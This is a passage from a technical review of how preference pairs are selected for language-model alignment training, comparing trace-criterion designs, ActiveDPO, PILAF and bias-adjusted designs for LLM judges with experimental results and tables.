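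Another synthetic test compared the trace design with Dope, an optimal design by Mukherjee and colleagues, and with a version of ActiveDPO that selects all its pairs in a single batch. The test had 200 prompts with 16 responses each and 12 features. The trace design had the smallest average loss at every budget, 4% to 44% below Dope and 58% to 61% below ActiveDPO. The comparison with Dope is fairer because both designs are fixed in advance, whereas ActiveDPO normally retrains the model between batches and loses that advantage in the single-batch version.

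In a test with a real language model, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one version, they had 1,000 prompts with two responses each and selected 175 pairs. In the other, they had 175 prompts with eight responses each and selected one of the 28 pairs for each prompt. The baseline took the first 175 pairs or the first two responses, which amounts to random selection if the samples are in random order. They trained with seven values of $\beta$, from 0.05 to 5, and averaged over 30 runs in one version and 80 in the other. In both, the trace design gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference policy than the baseline did.

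The last experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The design selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs, based on 128 features derived from the model's hidden layers. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses on 500 test prompts. Models trained on the trace design's pairs had a higher win rate than the baseline at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures.

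This is weak evidence for choosing pairs before labelling. The dataset has one pair per entry, so the design could choose which entries to label but not which responses to a prompt to compare. The baseline took the first pairs in the dataset, which aren't a random sample if the file groups dialogues by type. A win rate on 500 prompts also has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The film-review experiment is more convincing because it uses fresh responses, many repeated runs and a choice of responses within each prompt, but its model is small and its task is narrow.

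### Designs with other goals

Earlier designs for collecting preference labels had different targets. Dope chooses which of $L$ questions to collect human feedback on, so that a learned model correctly ranks the $K$ answers to each question. Mukherjee and colleagues cover both absolute ratings and rankings, and bound how many answers end up in the wrong order. They believe the method is close to optimal but have no lower bound to prove it. A policy doesn't need a fully correct ranking, since the order of two answers it would almost never write has little effect on users.

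Zhao and Jun, whose greedy rule appeared earlier, also derive a full design for getting every preference in the correct order. For each pair, they take the ratio of the margin's standard error to the margin's size, and the design minimizes the largest of these ratios. Nearly tied pairs have the largest ratios, so they get most of the labels. The trace criterion does not give near ties extra weight, because a policy loses little by confusing two answers of nearly equal reward.

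Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, select pairs with the aim of training a good reward model. They measure the model by simple regret, the largest reward lost on any prompt by picking the response with the highest estimated reward. They find a nearly optimal design with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight to the pair that most improves the design. People then label the selected pairs, and the reward model is fitted once.

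With $d$ features and $T$ comparisons, the regret is at most of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can beat that rate in the worst case. However, the constant factor is about 30 in the upper bound and only about 0.0017 in the lower bound. With rewards between −1 and 1 and 128 features, the upper bound guarantees nothing until $T$ reaches roughly 50 million.

Two results from Scheid and colleagues apply more widely. First, comparing the two best responses can reveal very little if their features are similar, so a method that searches for good responses is a poor way to learn what makes them good. Second, the designer needs to see the whole pool before choosing pairs. If prompts arrive one at a time in an unfavourable order, no selection method can guarantee that its regret shrinks as labels accumulate.

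*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the model generates the two responses. Its starting point is a mismatch between the DPO loss and the objective $J$. For each pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to the error in the predicted probability, $\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta \hat r)$, where $\Delta r^*$ is the true reward difference and $\Delta \hat r$ the implicit one. The gradient of $J$ depends on the error in the reward difference itself, $\Delta r^* - \Delta \hat r$. The mismatch is greatest for pairs with a large reward difference, because $\sigma$ is nearly flat there.

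Their remedy uses two variants of the current policy:

$$\pi^{+} \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{\hat r_\theta}, \qquad \pi^{-} \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{-\hat r_\theta}.$$

Some pairs consist of two responses from the policy itself. In the rest, one response comes from $\pi^+$, which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from $\pi^-$, which partly undoes it. Across both kinds, a pair's frequency is its frequency under the policy divided by $p(1-p)$. Relative to random sampling, a pair in which one response has a 98% predicted chance of winning is therefore 13 times as common as an evenly matched one. This cancels the flattening, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction.

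Feng and colleagues also derive how much information a comparison provides and conclude that useful pairs have similar rewards but very different gradients. Their own sampler nevertheless favours pairs whose rewards are far apart, because it is designed to make the information matrix proportional to the curvature of $J$, not to get the most information from each label. Precision therefore follows the variation in the policy's own answers, much as it does with random pairs in the table above.

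They tested a simplified version on Llama-3.1-8B with $\beta = 0.1$, using a reward model in place of human judges. Half the time, this version samples from the policy, and the other half it samples from the two variants. In the iterative setting, the model answers all the prompts before each round of training, and in the online setting it writes new responses at every step. The table gives the final reward, the divergence from the reference policy (KL), and $J$, which combines them.

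| Setting | Sampling method | Reward | KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Two random responses | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Iterative | Highest and lowest implicit reward of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| Iterative | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online | Two random responses | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Online | Highest and lowest implicit reward of eight | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
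| Online | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

In the iterative setting, PILAF matched the final reward of the other methods with about 40% less training and labelling. In the online setting, random sampling reached almost the same reward, and PILAF's advantage was mainly a smaller divergence from the reference. The same reward model produced both the labels and the final scores, so the gains in reward may not carry over to human judges. Generating a pair with PILAF takes on average 1.5 times as much computation as random sampling, while picking from eight responses takes four times as much. PILAF has no effect in the first round, when the policy equals the reference and the implicit reward is zero. The trace design covers that case, so the two could be combined.

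### Selecting with the model's own gradients

ActiveDPO, by Lin and colleagues, replaces fixed features with gradients of the implicit reward. It led to higher average rewards than random selection in most of their tests. They also tested active preference learning (APLP), a simple heuristic that prefers pairs with a large difference in estimated reward. APLP was unreliable, doing well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B.

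On Llama-2-7B, APLP started well and then fell behind. Lin and colleagues suggest that early in training, when the estimated rewards are inaccurate, many large differences between them favor the worse response and the labels correct these errors, but that later most large differences are correct, so a label only confirms what the model has already learned. A rule that ignores earlier labels can't adjust for this, whereas the matrix $V$ in ActiveDPO reduces the value of any comparison similar to those already made.

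ActiveDPO's advantage also has limits. On Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B, the selection methods ended up with similar results. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to differ less on very noisy data and on larger models, which is discouraging for developers of models much larger than 7 billion parameters. When Lin and colleagues measured win rates against the starting model instead of average rewards, ActiveDPO led mainly in the last few rounds.

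Scaling every gradient to the same length improved results on long answers to questions but made little difference on summaries, whose lengths vary less. Projecting the gradients to fewer than 8,192 dimensions made the selection worse, and using more dimensions did not improve it.

### When the judge is biased

All of these designs assume that the labels reflect the preferences the developer wants to learn. A developer who uses an AI judge instead of people can't rely on this assumption. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that active selection can make a judge's bias more harmful.

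A judge can be right on average over ordinary comparisons because its errors cancel out, as when it overrates some long answers and underrates others. An active method of choosing pairs changes the mix of comparisons, and the errors in the new mix may all push the learned reward in one direction. Checking the judge against human labels on ordinary pairs doesn't reveal this problem.

The other reason is that a label can be informative about the wrong thing. Du and colleagues model the judge's log-odds of preferring one response as

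$$X^{\top}\theta + W^{\top}a,$$

where $X$ is the difference in the features that people care about, $W$ is the difference in the features that trigger the judge's bias, and $\theta$ and $a$ are unknown. Let $A$ be the information about $\theta$, $B$ the information about $a$, and $C$ the overlap between them. The information about human preferences that remains after allowing for the bias is

$$A - C B^{-1} C^{\top}.$$

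For instance, suppose that people like detail and the judge also likes length. If the more detailed response is always longer by the same amount, the effects of detail and length on the labels can't be separated, so the labels give no information about how much people like detail. If the more detailed response is longer in 90% of the pairs and shorter in 10%, 36% of that information remains. If it is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, all of the information remains. A design criterion that uses only $A$ gives the three sets of pairs the same score.

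Du and colleagues' nuisance-adjusted optimal design uses the same kind of trace criterion as above, but with the remaining information in place of $A$. It also uses a small set of human labels, which the judge's bias doesn't affect. They tested it on 49,635 archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 AI judges, 15 random splits of the data, and 15 combinations of label budgets, ranging from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret here is the loss in policy quality compared with a reward model fitted to other human data, and accuracy is the share of human choices predicted correctly.

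| Selection method | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82 |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84 |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10 |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19 |
| Trace criterion without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21 |
| Trace criterion with the bias adjustment | 1.99 | 58.27 |

The adjustment lowered mean regret by 29.1% compared with the matched design without it, and it did better in 14 of the 15 splits. Both optimal designs without the adjustment also had clearly lower regret than random selection. But picking the most uncertain outcomes was worse than collecting no new labels. This is another case where a plausible heuristic did worse than random selection.

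D-optimal selection had lower regret than the unadjusted trace design, even though only the trace design targets policy quality. This counts against a general preference for the trace criterion, at least when the judge is biased. Random selection matched the D-optimal design in accuracy at predicting human choices, and the best method was only 0.05 points ahead of random. The regret measure depends on a fitted reward model with two features per judge, and Du and colleagues did not train language models on the selected pairs.

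The adjustment also depends on knowing which features trigger the judge's bias. Du and colleagues learn these from $m$ earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. With $n$ new judge labels, the expected regret is approximately

$$\frac{\Phi}{n} + \frac{K}{m},$$

where $\Phi$ depends on the design and $K$ measures how sensitive the design is to mistakes about the bias. The adjusted design has the smaller $\Phi$ but can have the larger $K$, so it can lose to the unadjusted one when $m$ is small. In a synthetic test with 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, the unadjusted design won when there were few earlier comparisons. The two were level at about 960 earlier comparisons, and the adjusted design was ahead by 1,920.

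The Chatbot Arena test had favourable conditions, with 8,575 earlier human comparisons, at least eight times the number of new judge labels. A developer with that many comparisons already has a sizeable preference dataset, and one without them may do better with the unadjusted design.

### Random pairs and the price of choosing

Most of the evidence for active selection comes from the people who developed the methods. In the independent test described earlier, Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs. They used four models of up to 7 billion parameters and a wide range of judges, from a weak reward model to GPT-5. With Skywork, a strong reward model, as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version in 50% to 60% of comparisons, whether pairs were selected actively or at random. Random selection also remained competitive when GPT-5 models judged the responses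 of Qwen2.5-7B, so poor labels don't explain the lack of a consistent gain.

The active method's one clear benefit, protecting Gemma-2B from collapse, also appeared under a second reward model. With Beaver, which scores safety, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average benchmark accuracy by 9.55 points, while active selection hardly changed it (+0.06 points). With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, active selection preserved accuracy better on every model but random selection won more comparisons, so the better method depends on whether the developer cares more about accuracy or harmlessness.

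Oh and colleagues tested the same kind of rule as APLP, which Lin and colleagues had already found unreliable. Together, the two studies are good evidence against this kind of rule, but not against optimal designs. Oh and colleagues leave methods that select for diversity as an open question, and much of what a design based on an information matrix provides is diversity.

However, any method may plausibly bring only small gains, because random pairs of fresh responses already reflect the variation in the policy's own answers. A method can improve on random pairs mainly by avoiding near-duplicates and by oversampling rare but important features. When the responses are varied and the important differences are common, neither helps much.

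The computation needed for scoring also varies widely between methods. The trace design needs one pass of the model over each response and one optimization before labelling starts. ActiveDPO needs a gradient for every response in every round. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, selecting 50 pairs took 3,000 gradients, or 60 per label, while training on those pairs four times took 400. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels cost far more than this computation, which is reasonable when the annotators are experts and the model is small.

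The argument for active selection is much weaker with AI judges, because labelling another pair often takes less computation than working out whether it is worth labelling. Oh and colleagues gave active and random selection the same number of labels, although active selection took about 20 times as long per round. Given equal running time, random selection could have collected many more labels.
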